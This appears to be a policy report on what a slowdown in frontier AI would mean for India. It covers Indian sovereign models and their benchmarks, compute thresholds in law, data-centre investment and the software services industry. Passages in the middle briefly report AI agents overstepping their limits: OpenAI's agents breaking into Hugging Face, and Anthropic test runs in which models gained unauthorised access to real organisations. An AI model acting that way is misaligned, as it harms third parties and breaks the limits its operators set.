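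Prabhu and Mathur propose two bets for India. The first is to invest heavily in chips, data centres, foundational models and researchers to compete in today's AI economy. The second is to pay universities to study how brains generalise, form abstractions and keep learning without losing what they already know. Companies avoid such questions because the answers may take decades and produce no immediate product. Prabhu and Mathur think the second bet may prove far more important, since "there is no enduring national advantage in being second at the same game".

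That last claim is doubtful, as Airbus spent decades behind Boeing before overtaking it. Prabhu and Mathur's research programme would combine neuroscience, mathematics and AI with philosophy and contemplative practice, to try to connect what people experience with what instruments measure. This could be a good way to study attention or consciousness, but it looks less promising for explaining how a child recognises a chair. People have almost no access to how they recognise things, so a meditator can report seeing a chair but not how she knew it was one.

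The proposal is nevertheless the most original of the arguments for carrying on, and a slowdown would help it in two ways. Prabhu and Mathur advise against building an Indian copy of GPT-6 Astra because the frontier will have moved by the time India reaches it, but it would move less if the companies slowed down. A slowdown would also protect the second bet, a research programme that needs decades and could be overtaken by AI systems that do research quickly. If progress continues at the speed Amodei describes, an American company's models might work out the principles of efficient learning while the Indian universities' programme is still at an early stage.

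Success would bring a problem that Prabhu and Mathur do not discuss. Some rules apply only to models whose training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, exceeds a *training threshold*. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A model trained to the same ability with a thousandth of the compute would fall below any such threshold, and many people could afford to use the method. India would then be at the frontier, and nobody could say that it added little to the risk. A breakthrough in efficiency could greatly help a country short of chips and electricity, but it would also make dangerous AI much harder to control.

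### India's older words for alignment

Manish Ranjan's column of 3 October, *The Last Face In The Queue*, belongs to neither camp. Outlook India describes him as an officer of the Indian Administrative Service, the senior civil service, who has written eight books on AI. Ranjan (2026) starts from Coxon's resignation and Amodei's plea for a slowdown. He argues that the drama conceals civilisation's oldest problem, which is how to teach conduct to a power greater than oneself. AI companies call this alignment, but he argues that India has older words for it, which the world now needs.

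His sources include the emperor Ashoka's rock edicts from the third century BC, the Indian Constitution and the sacred *sarna* groves of Jharkhand. He also cites the "talisman" in which Gandhi advised anyone in doubt to recall the face of the poorest person they had seen and ask whether the step they were considering would be of any use to that person.

Ranjan's proposal would give India a part in AI safety that requires no frontier model, and a handful of American companies should not be the only people deciding how AI ought to behave. But alignment involves both choosing how a machine should behave and getting it to behave that way reliably, and the traditions he draws on help mostly with the choice. Existing texts already forbid break-ins like the one OpenAI's agents carried out at Hugging Face, but researchers lack a dependable way to make an agent follow such a rule while it pursues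 some other goal. Finding one will take time, which if anything favours Amodei's side of the argument.

The talisman is more useful as a test of Indian policy. Applying it means judging every AI project by whom it helps, which is a stricter standard than how many people use it.

### When the adopted systems are unsafe

The adoption-first position assumes that the systems India adopts will do roughly what their users want. Much of the September alarm was about evidence that they sometimes do not. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its own models and found three in which the models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations (MK, 2026, *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*).

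Three in 141,006 is about one in 47,000. A failure that rare may not worry a single company, but it may happen regularly in a country of 1.4 billion people that adopts AI on the scale supporters have in mind. At that rate, a country whose firms gave AI agents a million tasks a day would have about 21 break-ins daily. This figure is only an illustration. Tests often push models towards misbehaviour that ordinary office work would not provoke, and users' own controls would stop some of it, but agents are also becoming more capable.

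Researchers cited in *The AI Slowdown debate is back* (2026), an explainer in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, say, however, that safety has to catch up before anyone deploys frontier AI at scale. *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, has warned that AI could enable cyberattacks, fraud and manipulation. The experts in Chatterjee's article want stronger testing and clearer accountability as India moves from chatbots, which only answer questions, to agents.

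That distinction suggests how much of the case for adoption first still holds. A tool that translates a crop advisory into Marathi can make mistakes, some of them harmful, but it cannot move money or change a hospital's records. Waiting for the frontier companies to solve alignment before using such tools would deprive people of benefits for little extra safety. But an agent with passwords and authority to spend should be tested before it is adopted. Sandip Patel, a technology executive whom Kumari quotes in Business Standard, wants Indian AI to be affordable, useful and secure. For agents, security is the hardest of these to achieve, and it is hard for the buyer to check.

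Wide adoption also exposes many users to the same flaws. If a hundred Indian banks run agents on the same two or three foreign models, a single flaw can reach all of them in the same week, whereas a bug in software that one bank wrote for itself would rarely affect the others. The banks also can't repair the models themselves. As adoption succeeds, India depends more on how carefully a few companies test their models before release. This is the strongest reason for a government that puts adoption first to want those companies to take their time.

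## India's own AI models and their distance from the frontier

Nearly everyone who wants India to keep developing AI assumes that it is far behind the frontier. Indian developers have published enough about their models, and the government enough about the compute it allocates, to show that this is true for general-purpose models. But the gap in compute is much wider than the gap in ability, and this affects which slowdown rules would apply to Indian developers.

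### The Mission's twenty models

On 22 July 2026 Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that the IndiaAI Mission had chosen twenty proposals for sovereign models, twelve for large language models and eight for small language models. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) lists the projects he singled out: Sarvam's models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, Gnani.ai's speech-to-speech model, BharatGen's multilingual models and a video generator from Avataar AI. Parameters are the numbers in a model that are adjusted during training, and models with more of them are usually more capable and more expensive to train.

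BharatGen, a consortium led by the engineering institute IIT Bombay, has the most money and the most ambitious goal. The Mission awarded it 988.6 crore rupees (roughly $110 million) to build a model of up to one trillion parameters that handles text, speech and images, Entrepreneur reported. That would be about ten times the size of Sarvam's larger model but less than half the size of Qwen3.8, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.4 trillion parameters.

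Sarvam has published the most about its work. According to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, it trained both models from scratch in India on the Mission's compute, and anyone can download them. Each is a "mixture of experts", which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). The larger model uses about 10 billion per token and the smaller one 2.4 billion. This keeps the cost of training and running them low for their size.

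In November, Soket Labs released EKA-1, which covers English and India's 22 scheduled (constitutionally recognised) languages, and ZenteiQ released Dhīr in versions with 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) noted that Dhīr can run on a phone without an internet connection, which suits government offices and factories with poor coverage.

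Chariot-1, launched later that month, drew the most attention of these launches. The ministry counts its builder, Chariot Artificial Intelligence, among the first four teams the Mission selected. Entrepreneur's earlier list of those four instead includes Gan AI, a start-up also founded by Chariot's co-founder Suvrat Bhooshan, so Chariot is probably its successor. The language model comes in three sizes, the largest with 10.7 billion parameters, of which 4 billion are active at a time, according to Faisal (2026), in *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages*. The "first" in that title is wrong, since Sarvam released its models months earlier.

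Chariot's published results are mostly about efficiency. A method called IndicShift maps 1,012 characters from twelve Indian scripts to 350 shared letters, so the model can apply what it learns in one script to another. Indian text then needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than with OpenAI's tokenizer, the ministry said in a statement reported in IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Fewer tokens make a model cheaper to run. Performance in Indian languages also rose by 5% to 8% for the same compute. Another method trains all three model sizes in one run, 62% faster than training them separately, but it doesn't make training a single large model cheaper.

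None of this shows how well Chariot-1 reasons or writes code. The company makes more specific claims about speech. Its October press release, which Odisha Diary reproduced in *Homegrown AI lab Chariot’s new speech model outperforms Google* (2026), calls Chariot "a frontier AI research lab". That is generous for a company whose largest language model has 10.7 billion parameters, but less so for its speech recognition. In the company's own tests on the ten most spoken Indian languages, its speech model was more accurate than Google's and every other rival tested. Indian AI in general can fairly be described as behind the frontier, but that may not be true of transcribing Odia.

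### How the models score

The best independent evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines tests of coding, reasoning, knowledge and agentic work into one score, the Intelligence Index. The company's *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), published at the start of April, gives the larger model 18 and the smaller one 12. At the end of that month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with 60, and the best models from Google and Anthropic had 57, according to the company's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, scored 54, so India was nearly as far behind China as behind the US.

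Size explains only part of the gap. Among open-weight models of about 100 billion parameters, Sarvam 105B scored below OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (33), Mistral Small 4 (27) and the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air (23). The smaller Sarvam model was even further behind its peers, scoring 12 to GLM-4.7-Flash's 30, though it uses fewer parameters per token than they do.

Sarvam 105B does better on Sarvam's own list of fourteen tests, beating GLM-4.5-Air on all but one. Both sets of results can be accurate, because they cover different skills. Sarvam's list has many mathematics and exam questions, and some of its tests are now too easy to separate good models. On one, all four models compared score between 97% and 99%. The Intelligence Index also includes long command-line tasks, of which Sarvam 105B completed 1.5% and GLM-4.5-Air 20.5%. Both Sarvam models did badly on another of its tests, a knowledge test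 that penalises wrong answers, because they tend to guess when they should decline to answer.

The command-line result matters most for safety, because an agent has to be good at command-line work to break into other people's computers, as OpenAI's agent did at Hugging Face. Sarvam 105B is fairly good at some other agent tasks, such as searching the web, but it fails 98% of command-line tasks, so it is unlikely to be capable of such a break-in.

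The gap has probably widened since April. In September, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the top score of 53 on a harder version of the index. Scores from the two versions are not comparable. MiMo V2.5 Pro, for example, scored 54 in April and 26 on the September version. If Sarvam 105B's score fell in the same proportion, it would be about 9.

On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, Sarvam reports 45% for its larger model. Anthropic reported 49% for a Claude model in October 2024, about a year and a half before Sarvam's release. The lag looks shorter in mathematics, where Sarvam 105B scored 88% on a set of competition problems and OpenAI's o4-mini, from April 2025, scored 93%. Neither of the older models was still at the frontier when Sarvam released its own, but a lag of one or two years is short compared with the time it takes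 to pass a law.

Sarvam does best in Indian languages. It translated 110 English prompts into the 22 scheduled languages, each in its own script and in Roman letters. Google's Gemini 3 then chose the better of two models' answers, and Sarvam 105B won 90% of the comparisons on average. Sarvam designed the test, and an AI judge may be weak in Santali or Manipuri. Still, including Roman letters was sensible, because many Indians use them to type messages.

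### What 9.3 million GPU-hours can train

By July the Mission had allocated 9.318 million GPU-hours to 237 projects, and ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) gives the same figure for August. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to the launch reports that Prabhu and Mathur cite. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would use the Mission's whole allocation in 93 hours and the average project's share in 24 minutes.

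OpenAI has not disclosed how long the run took. If it took three months, the Mission's allocation comes to about 4% of the run's chip-hours. This probably understates the gap, because OpenAI is likely to have used newer chips than most of those available through the Mission, and newer chips do more work per hour.

Converting GPU-hours into arithmetic operations takes two more assumptions. Suppose every chip were an Nvidia H100, which can do at most about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Suppose also that training used 40% of this speed, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Then:

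9.318 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 operations

The assumption about the chips is generous, since the Mission's suppliers also offer slower ones. Well-run training of large models typically reaches 40%, but the figure is often lower for mixture-of-experts models. A realistic total might be half as much.

The GPU-hour figure is also uncertain. According to NVIDIA, Sarvam trained on at least 4,096 H100s, and that cluster alone would use up 9.3 million GPU-hours in about three months. The official figure may therefore leave out some of the compute that the Mission gave to the builders of sovereign models.

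The allocation also doesn't measure how much compute India has. Kashmir Life's *IndiaAI Mission* puts the number of GPUs under the programme at 38,000. Running day and night, they would deliver 9.3 million GPU-hours in about ten days. India's developers seem to be short of money and large training projects as well as chips, and the government could change the first two fairly quickly if it wanted to.

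### One model against the legal thresholds

A standard rule of thumb estimates the compute used to train a single model as 6 × active parameters × training tokens. For each token, the model does about two operations per active parameter to make its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

Sarvam trained its larger model, which has 10 billion active parameters, on 12 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 10 billion × 12 trillion, or 7.2 × 10^23 operations. The smaller model was trained on 16 trillion tokens but has only 2.4 billion active parameters, so its total is 2.3 × 10^23. The formula leaves out failed experiments and most of the later training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Even if these tripled the larger model's total, it would still be less than a quarter of the European Union's threshold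 for systemic risk, 10^25 operations.

California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | Operations | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B | 2.3 × 10^23 | 2% |
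| Sarvam 105B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7% |
| A trillion-parameter model, one tenth active, 12 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | 7.2 × 10^24 | 72% |
| The Mission's whole allocation to July 2026 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 130% |
| California's threshold | 10^26 | 1,000% |

Sarvam 105B would need fourteen times as much compute to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about 140 times as much to reach California's threshold of 10^26. Developers elsewhere have already passed both. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, has counted 33 public models at or above 10^25. xAI's Grok-3 was the first model in its data to pass 10^26, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

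Sarvam has already trained models with more than 10^23 operations, the threshold above which the European Commission's guidelines treat a model that generates language as "general-purpose". If Sarvam offers these models in the EU, it has to publish a summary of their training data and follow a copyright policy, although it is exempt from some other paperwork because the models are open. These duties would cost Sarvam some legal fees and hardly slow it down.

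The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 trigger duties such as assessing risks and reporting incidents, but they don't slow anyone down either. A law on pacing would still have to define the models it covers, and legislators often reuse an existing definition.

### Which slowdown rules would reach Indian developers

A limit that rose with the best models would not affect Indian developers as long as they stayed behind. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would not affect them in practice either, because no Indian model is yet good enough at AI research for the wait to matter.

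A compute threshold at the EU's level of 10^25 operations would not affect any model Sarvam has released, but it could affect the next generation. At the speeds assumed above, that much compute takes about 7 million GPU-hours, or ten weeks on 4,096 H100s. Sarvam says it will now train much larger models, and it may already have access to enough chips to exceed the threshold. BharatGen's trillion-parameter model could also exceed it. If a tenth of that model's parameters were active, about the same proportion as in Sarvam 105B, it would reach the threshold at 17 trillion training tokens, only slightly more than Sarvam's smaller model used.

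California's threshold is much further away. Reaching it would take about 70 million GPU-hours, more than seven times the Mission's allocation. All 38,000 GPUs could do it in eleven weeks if they were H100s working as one machine, but they are spread among the Mission's suppliers and serve many customers. An Indian run of this size is unlikely before 2028, but at least one is likely by the start of 2030, when Epoch AI expects more than 200 models above 10^26.

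Indian developers could also cross a threshold by building on another company's model. Sarvam's earlier model, Sarvam M, was a reworked version of Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral. California's definition of a frontier developer counts the compute used for the original training as well as for later modifications, so a Bengaluru company that reworked a large enough Chinese open-weight model might qualify after a few weeks' work on a modest number of chips.

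Fixed limits on capability would probably restrict Indian developers sooner than compute thresholds like California's, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked for a pause on anything more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and outside estimates put its training compute at around 2 × 10^25 operations. The Indian start-up Sarvam reports 91% for its larger model, with roughly a thirtieth of the compute. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the progress, because MMLU is old and its questions have leaked into training data. But if governments had made the letter's limit permanent law, it would arguably have stopped Sarvam three years later.

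The effects of a limit on particular dangerous skills would be harder to predict. Soket's chief executive says his company tailored EKA-1 to Indian banking, finance and cybersecurity. Skill at finding weak points in a bank's network helps both defenders and attackers, so a small specialised model might exceed a limit on hacking ability that a much larger general model stays under. Indian developers therefore have more reason to care how a capability limit measures cyber skills than how it measures mathematics.

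Limits on chip supply could affect Indian developers immediately, whatever they train. Lan (2026) points out in *Can India shake off the label of being ‘shorted by AI’?* that India cannot mass-produce advanced chips and is far behind the US and China in compute. Lan works at a Chinese foreign-policy institute and was writing in a state newspaper, which has an interest in stressing India's dependence on American chips, but India does depend on them. If the US tried to slow AI by selling fewer chips abroad, even a group training a small model for rural clinics could lose access.

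In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped most countries, including India, at about 50,000 advanced GPUs over three years, with some exceptions. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before it took effect. A fleet the size of the Mission's, if it consisted of new H100s, would have used about three quarters of such a cap, leaving little for private companies. India would do much better under a limit on the size of individual training clusters. Under a 10,000-chip limit, for example, Sarvam could have trained both its models without needing approval, while OpenAI could not have trained GPT-6 Astra.

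## Data centres built in India for foreign AI companies

India's own AI developers use little compute by American standards, but foreign companies plan to install a lot of it in India. The pace of US AI investment affects the Indian economy most directly through these companies' data centres. When Google or Microsoft expects more demand for AI, it raises its construction budget and spends some of the money on Indian land, builders, cooling equipment and power. It then pays to run the centre, or rents space in someone else's, for as long as it needs the capacity. If it later expects less demand, it can cancel the sites it hasn't started building.

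The Indian fund manager SBI Funds expects AI capital spending to average 3.6% of US GDP between 2025 and 2032, according to IANS's *India likely to benefit from slowdown in AI investment cycle* (2026). The figure was 1.1% in the dot-com boom and 2.2% in the nineteenth-century railway boom. At the US economy's present size, 3.6% is more than $1 trillion a year. If 2% of that were spent in India, the country would receive over $20 billion a year.

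### Capacity and the largest projects

The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they can supply to their machines. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is enough for several hundred thousand advanced AI chips. India had about 1,575 MW in August 2026, up from 375 MW in 2020, according to government figures cited in EconoTimes' *India Could Gain From U.S. AI Spending Cooldown, Mittal Says* (2026). The rating agency Crisil expects the capacity that operators build and rent out to reach about 7.5 GW by March 2030, five times the current level.

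Other forecasts for 2030 range from 6.5 GW (IANS, *India's data centre capacity likely to quadruple to 6.5 GW by 2030*, 2026) to 12 GW (IANS, *India’s data centre capacity likely to surge 40 pc annually*, 2026). The 12 GW forecast partly reflects a different way of counting, since it starts from 2.2 GW in 2025, well above the government's figure for 2026.

Even the lower forecasts require much faster building. The property consultancy CBRE counted about 130 MW of new capacity in the first half of 2026 and expected just over 200 MW in the second, according to IANS's *India's likely to add 200 MW data centre capacity in H2* (2026). India would have to add more than 1.6 GW a year to reach Crisil's figure, about five times the total expected for 2026.

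In October 2025, Google announced the best-known foreign project, a $15 billion investment over five years that includes its first AI hub in India. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft followed two months later with its largest investment in Asia. Iyer, a writer on Indo-Pacific affairs, puts the two commitments together at more than $32 billion, which implies about $17 billion for Microsoft. Indian companies are also building data centres. In *Mukesh Ambani, Chairman and Managing Director, Reliance Industries Limited*, a text on the telecoms site tele.net, Ambani promises 10 trillion rupees (roughly $110 billion) over seven years. Reliance expected the first 120 MW of its data centres at Jamnagar, in Gujarat, to open in the second half of 2026.

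Companies can announce data centres without building them, and estimates of the total announced differ. CBRE puts commitments since 2021 at about $173 billion and attributes only a little over 15% of that to demand for AI. The rest is for ordinary business such as cloud storage and banking records, and most of it would survive a slump in AI.

### Who qualifies for the tax holiday

Foreign cloud companies had long worried that using servers in India would give them a taxable presence there, and so expose part of their worldwide profits to Indian tax. In her February 2026 budget, Nirmala Sitharaman offered them an exemption that runs from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2047. The Finance Act 2026 attached several conditions, which International Tax Review's *Rewiring digital nexus*, Taxmann's *Finance Bill 2026* and TaxGuru describe:

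- The Indian government has named the foreign company in an official notification.
- An Indian company owns and operates the data centre under an approved scheme, and the government has notified the centre as well.
- The foreign company does not itself own or operate any of the centre's physical infrastructure.
- The foreign company serves users in India only through an Indian reseller.

The government soon moved to relax these terms. A bill introduced in August would remove the separate notifications for companies and centres and accept centres that an operator leases, according to IANS's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026). Nasscom, the technology industry's trade body, had argued that the exemption should not depend on many approvals.

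The ownership rule allows the Indian company to be the foreign company's own subsidiary. For such cases, the Finance Ministry's release, which TaxGuru (2026) reproduces, sets a "safe harbour" under which the tax authorities will accept a reported profit of 15% on costs without dispute. If Google's subsidiary spends $100 million a year running a centre for its parent, it can report a profit of $15 million, on which India collects a little under $4 million at a tax rate of about 25%. India collects the same amount whether Google earns $200 million or $2 billion from the foreign customers it serves from the centre.

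The tax holiday covers income from customers abroad but not from services to Indian users, as Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty* explains. A foreign company therefore gains most by using its Indian data centres to serve customers abroad. This leaves India more exposed to a fall in foreign demand for AI than it would have been without the tax holiday.

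### More compute than India uses

On 27 October 2026 Ankit Tiwari and Reva Goujon of Rhodium Group, an American research firm, published *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, the most sceptical account of the boom. It draws on figures for investment commitments, capacity, construction costs and electricity, and on Indian and American policy. Tiwari and Goujon count more than $300 billion of commitments in the past year and expect operating capacity to at least triple within three years. They conclude that India is building AI compute faster than it can use it, so the new centres will mainly serve the worldwide networks of the *hyperscalers*, the few companies that run the largest clouds, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

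They attribute the boom largely to the tax holiday and to concessions from Indian states on land, power and duties. Low construction costs also help, since Mumbai is the world's second-cheapest major hub for building a data centre, after Shanghai. India also added a record 50 GW of renewable power in 2025, and average wholesale electricity prices fell by 16%.

Getting that power to a data centre is harder. In the second quarter of 2026, India curtailed more than 8,100 gigawatt-hours of solar power, 11% of the total, because the grid could not carry it. That averages about 3.7 GW, more than twice what all the country's data centres can draw, but it is available only by day, and data centres also run at night. Industrial users pay surcharges and transmission fees on top of the wholesale price, and a typical project can need 30 to 40 approvals.

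Tiwari and Goujon attribute the idle compute mainly to low domestic demand for AI, which persists even though the state subsidises the price. The GPU-hours that the government's own programme had allocated by July would keep its chips busy for about ten days, which is consistent with this explanation. India's large software firms mostly deploy AI for customers abroad, and its sovereign models have struggled to compete with frontier ones.

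Other analysts add more practical reasons. Regulators require banks and some other sensitive sectors to keep data in India, but companies store and process most other Indian data abroad, according to Takshashila Institution's *Building India’s Data Centres* (2025). Outlook Respawn's *India’s GPU Rental Market Grows as AI Compute Access Lags* (2026) describes start-ups struggling to get access to chips while many sit underused. So some of the idle capacity may come from poor distribution, which would be easier to fix than a lack of customers.

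JLL, another property consultancy, found that a record-low 2.8% of data-centre space was vacant, according to IANS's *India's data centre capacity expected to jump to 6 GW by 2029* (2026). Cushman & Wakefield, a third, found that 14.9% was vacant in rented centres over roughly the same period, according to IANS's *India's data center capacity surges to 1,789 MW in Jan-June* (2026). These figures seem to contradict Rhodium's claim but don't disprove it, because vacancy measures whether somebody has leased the space. A cloud company can lease a full hall in Mumbai and use it for customers in Singapore, or leave half the chips idle.

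### Rhodium on India's alignment with the US

In Tiwari and Goujon's account, India has too few customers for its capacity, while American companies have more demand than they can serve at home and want to supply other countries before China can offer a complete alternative. They conclude that a country that hosts foreign compute, uses foreign models and sells foreign firms the service of deploying them "cannot be neutral in this geopolitical climate".

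Singapore hosts large American data centres and still gets on well with Beijing. India depends on Chinese inputs for its factories, which gives it a reason to avoid taking sides, as Tiwari and Goujon acknowledge. They expect New Delhi to ask for reliable access to frontier models, stable tariffs and a significant role in allied manufacturing, in return for closer alignment.

India would find it hard to stay neutral on renting computing capacity to Chinese developers. These developers are short of compute, and Tiwari and Goujon expect them to want India's spare capacity for as long as US export controls don't fully cover remote use. Amodei's plan for a slowdown relies on those controls to preserve the American lead. If American companies slowed down and left Indian data centres half empty, Chinese developers could become the obvious tenants, and the slowdown would help the competitor that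 Washington worries about most. The US could try to close the gap with its own rules, but would probably also want India's help in checking who uses the chips. This gives India some influence over a slowdown even though it has no frontier AI company.

### Whether a slowdown would empty the centres

If the centres are built for foreign customers, a slowdown abroad could leave India with empty buildings and unpaid loans. Crisil warns that developers take on heavy debt before their projects earn anything. At 9% interest, a centre that stands empty for two years adds nearly a fifth to its owner's debt, so a delay in demand can ruin a developer even if the rest of the forecast was right.

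Contracts offer some protection, since Crisil estimates that customers have already signed for more than 95% of the capacity under construction. But most of the new capacity is still in planning, and a foreign company can withdraw from it at little cost. Cushman & Wakefield counts 3,351 MW in planning in the seven largest markets and only 509 MW under construction.

Sunil Bharti Mittal predicted the opposite in an interview that NDTV published on 13 November. He said that if AI investment in the US cooled, India could have room to attract more computing and data-centre projects. Mittal said "superintelligence is here to stay" and compared the boom with the dot-com years, expecting that investors might suffer a shakeout while the technology survived.

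Mittal has a large stake in this because he chairs Bharti Enterprises, whose telecoms company, Airtel, wants to expand its data centres to 1 GW. ANI's *Airtel Bets on Fintech, Cloud & Data Centres for Growth* (2026) reported that Airtel's data-centre arm, Nxtra, was raising $1 billion. Informist's *Bharti Airtel arm to build AI hub data centre in Google deal* (2025) reported that an Airtel company would also build a data centre for Google's AI hub. Mittal therefore needs investors to believe that trouble in America would not spread to India, though he might still be right.

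The dot-com crash partly supports Mittal's view. After it, the Tata group's telecoms company VSNL bought an undersea cable network from the American firm Tyco for $130 million, a small fraction of what it had cost to build. But VSNL gained because it bought existing assets cheaply, while Mittal's company is among those now building expensive new ones. AI chips also lose value much faster than cables.

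Whether he is right about data centres depends on why American investment cools. He is most likely to be right if demand for AI keeps growing but companies cannot build enough in the US, because they would then look abroad for sites, and India's are cheap. Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs* (2026) describes problems with building in the US, and Compute Forecast's *America’s Political AI Backlash Is India’s Opportunity, But Not a Guarantee* argues that political opposition could push projects towards India. These obstacles would slow American construction, but not necessarily AI.

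A financial downturn would be much worse for India. *Dead Load* (Rastogi, 2026) recounts that the main index of US chip shares fell 12.25% on 5 November, its worst day since March 2020. If lenders lose confidence, the hyperscalers will have less to spend everywhere. A mild downturn might still favour cheap locations such as Mumbai. In a severe one, companies would fill the centres they already have before paying for new ones, however cheap.

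SBI Funds argues that money leaving AI could come to India anyway. Indian share indices rose by 2% to 3% in October, while Korea's market, which depends heavily on AI, fell by 16%. This is good news for Indian shares but doesn't support Mittal's prediction, because investors who buy them to get away from AI are unlikely to want to pay for data centres.

A safety slowdown of the kind Amodei proposed would mostly affect training. Companies will probably keep most frontier training in the US, near their engineers and under tight security, and use Indian centres mainly to run finished models and ordinary cloud services. If an agent works on a task for an hour, the distance between the user and a server in Mumbai hardly matters. Use of existing models could therefore keep growing during a slowdown, and so could Indian centres. Less training might also free scarce chips and power equipment for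 projects in India.

A slowdown could also free capacity in the companies' home countries that would compete with India's. A company that has 10 GW of compute, uses half for training and cuts training by a third would free almost 1.7 GW, slightly more than the capacity of all India's data centres. It could run its existing models on that before renting capacity abroad. Companies would probably use some of the freed capacity for safety tests, and growing demand might soon absorb the rest.

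A fall in the use of existing models would hurt India more directly than a slowdown in training. Hindustan Times' *Today’s AI infrastructure could be toast tomorrow* (2026) warns that customers will have less reason to rent AI once it is cheap enough to own and run. A business that can run a good model on its own computers does not need data centre space in Mumbai. But people usually use more AI when it gets cheaper, so total demand could rise or fall.

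The main danger for India is that a safety slowdown might cause a financial downturn. Investors have paid for rapid growth, and some would sell if governments limited it. A wait of 60 to 90 days between models should not cause a downturn by itself, since data centres take years to build, but an open-ended pause might.

India has less to lose than the headline investment figures suggest. JLL estimates that 4.4 GW of new capacity will need $110 billion, or $25 million per MW. Crisil estimates that the build-out will need more than 3 trillion rupees, or about $5.5 million per MW. The difference is most likely because JLL includes the computers and Crisil counts little more than the buildings and their power supply. If so, over three quarters of the money goes on equipment, most of which India imports. The largest losses in India would fall on developers with large debts, and on states that gave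 up land and revenue for jobs that, as Rhodium warns, the centres cannot provide.

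## India's software services industry and the speed of AI

Data centres employ few people once built, while India's software and outsourcing firms employ roughly 5.4 million, according to *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026), a study of AI and hiring. These firms sell the kind of work at which AI models have improved fastest. Of the large sectors of India's economy, theirs is probably the most likely to gain from slower progress in frontier AI.

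### How the firms earn money

A bank in Chicago hires an Indian firm to maintain its payment software. The firm assigns a team, mostly in Bengaluru or Chennai, and bills for the team's time at rates well above Indian salaries but well below American ones. To earn more, the firm adds people. It keeps costs down by putting many recent graduates, whom the industry calls freshers, under a few experienced managers. *The AI divide* (Jha, 2026) describes a system built on "inexpensive execution, standardised processes and billable human effort".

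AI that writes code reduces the hours a software firm can bill. If a job takes 100,000 hours at $30 an hour, the client pays $3 million. If AI tools save 30% of the time, the bill falls to $2.1 million, and the firm must find about 43% more work to earn what it did before. Under a fixed-price contract, the firm can keep the saving until the contract comes up for renewal and the client asks for a discount.

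A BNP Paribas report on 15 Indian firms found that clients already "demand pass-back of the productivity gains", according to IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026). So far this has hurt growth more than profit. In the quarter to September, TCS, the largest firm, and Infosys kept their operating margins at 24% and 21%, with some help from AI, according to Dhruvaraj's *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (2026). But EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026) reported that TCS's revenue grew by only 0.5% from the previous quarter and Wipro's did not grow at all.

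The firms also sell AI work. TCS puts its AI revenue at $3.1 billion a year, roughly a tenth of its total. However, the firms define AI revenue differently, and some of it probably replaces revenue from older work for the same clients.

### Exports, revenue and jobs

Judging by its exports, India's software industry doesn't seem to be in trouble. Software exports rose 8.2% to $221.4 billion in the financial year 2025-26, according to the Reserve Bank's annual survey, which covers computer services and outsourced office work. The US bought 54.1% of them, and firms delivered 91.7% without sending staff to the client, according to IANS's *India's IT software exports rise 9.5 pc to cross $239 bn* (2026). The total is partly an estimate because only 2,363 of the 7,569 companies contacted replied, but those companies account for about 89% of it.

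Two other series, which measure somewhat different things, grew faster. Software exports in the balance of payments rose 12.8% to $203.7 billion, and Nasscom's figure for technology exports rose about 13% to $264.4 billion.

The large listed firms got little of this growth. Business Standard calculated in *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026) that revenue at the ten largest rose 3.6% to $93.3 billion. That equals 45.8% of software exports on the balance-of-payments measure, the lowest share in 20 years and down from a peak of 71.9% in 2017-18.

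The most likely explanation for the big firms' falling share is that multinationals now run their own technology offices in India, known as global capability centres. A bank that once hired Infosys can employ its own engineers in Hyderabad, which is bad for Infosys but not obviously bad for Indian engineers. The decline began more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI cannot have started it. AI may be speeding it up, though, because a small in-house team with good AI tools can take back work that used to need a large contractor.

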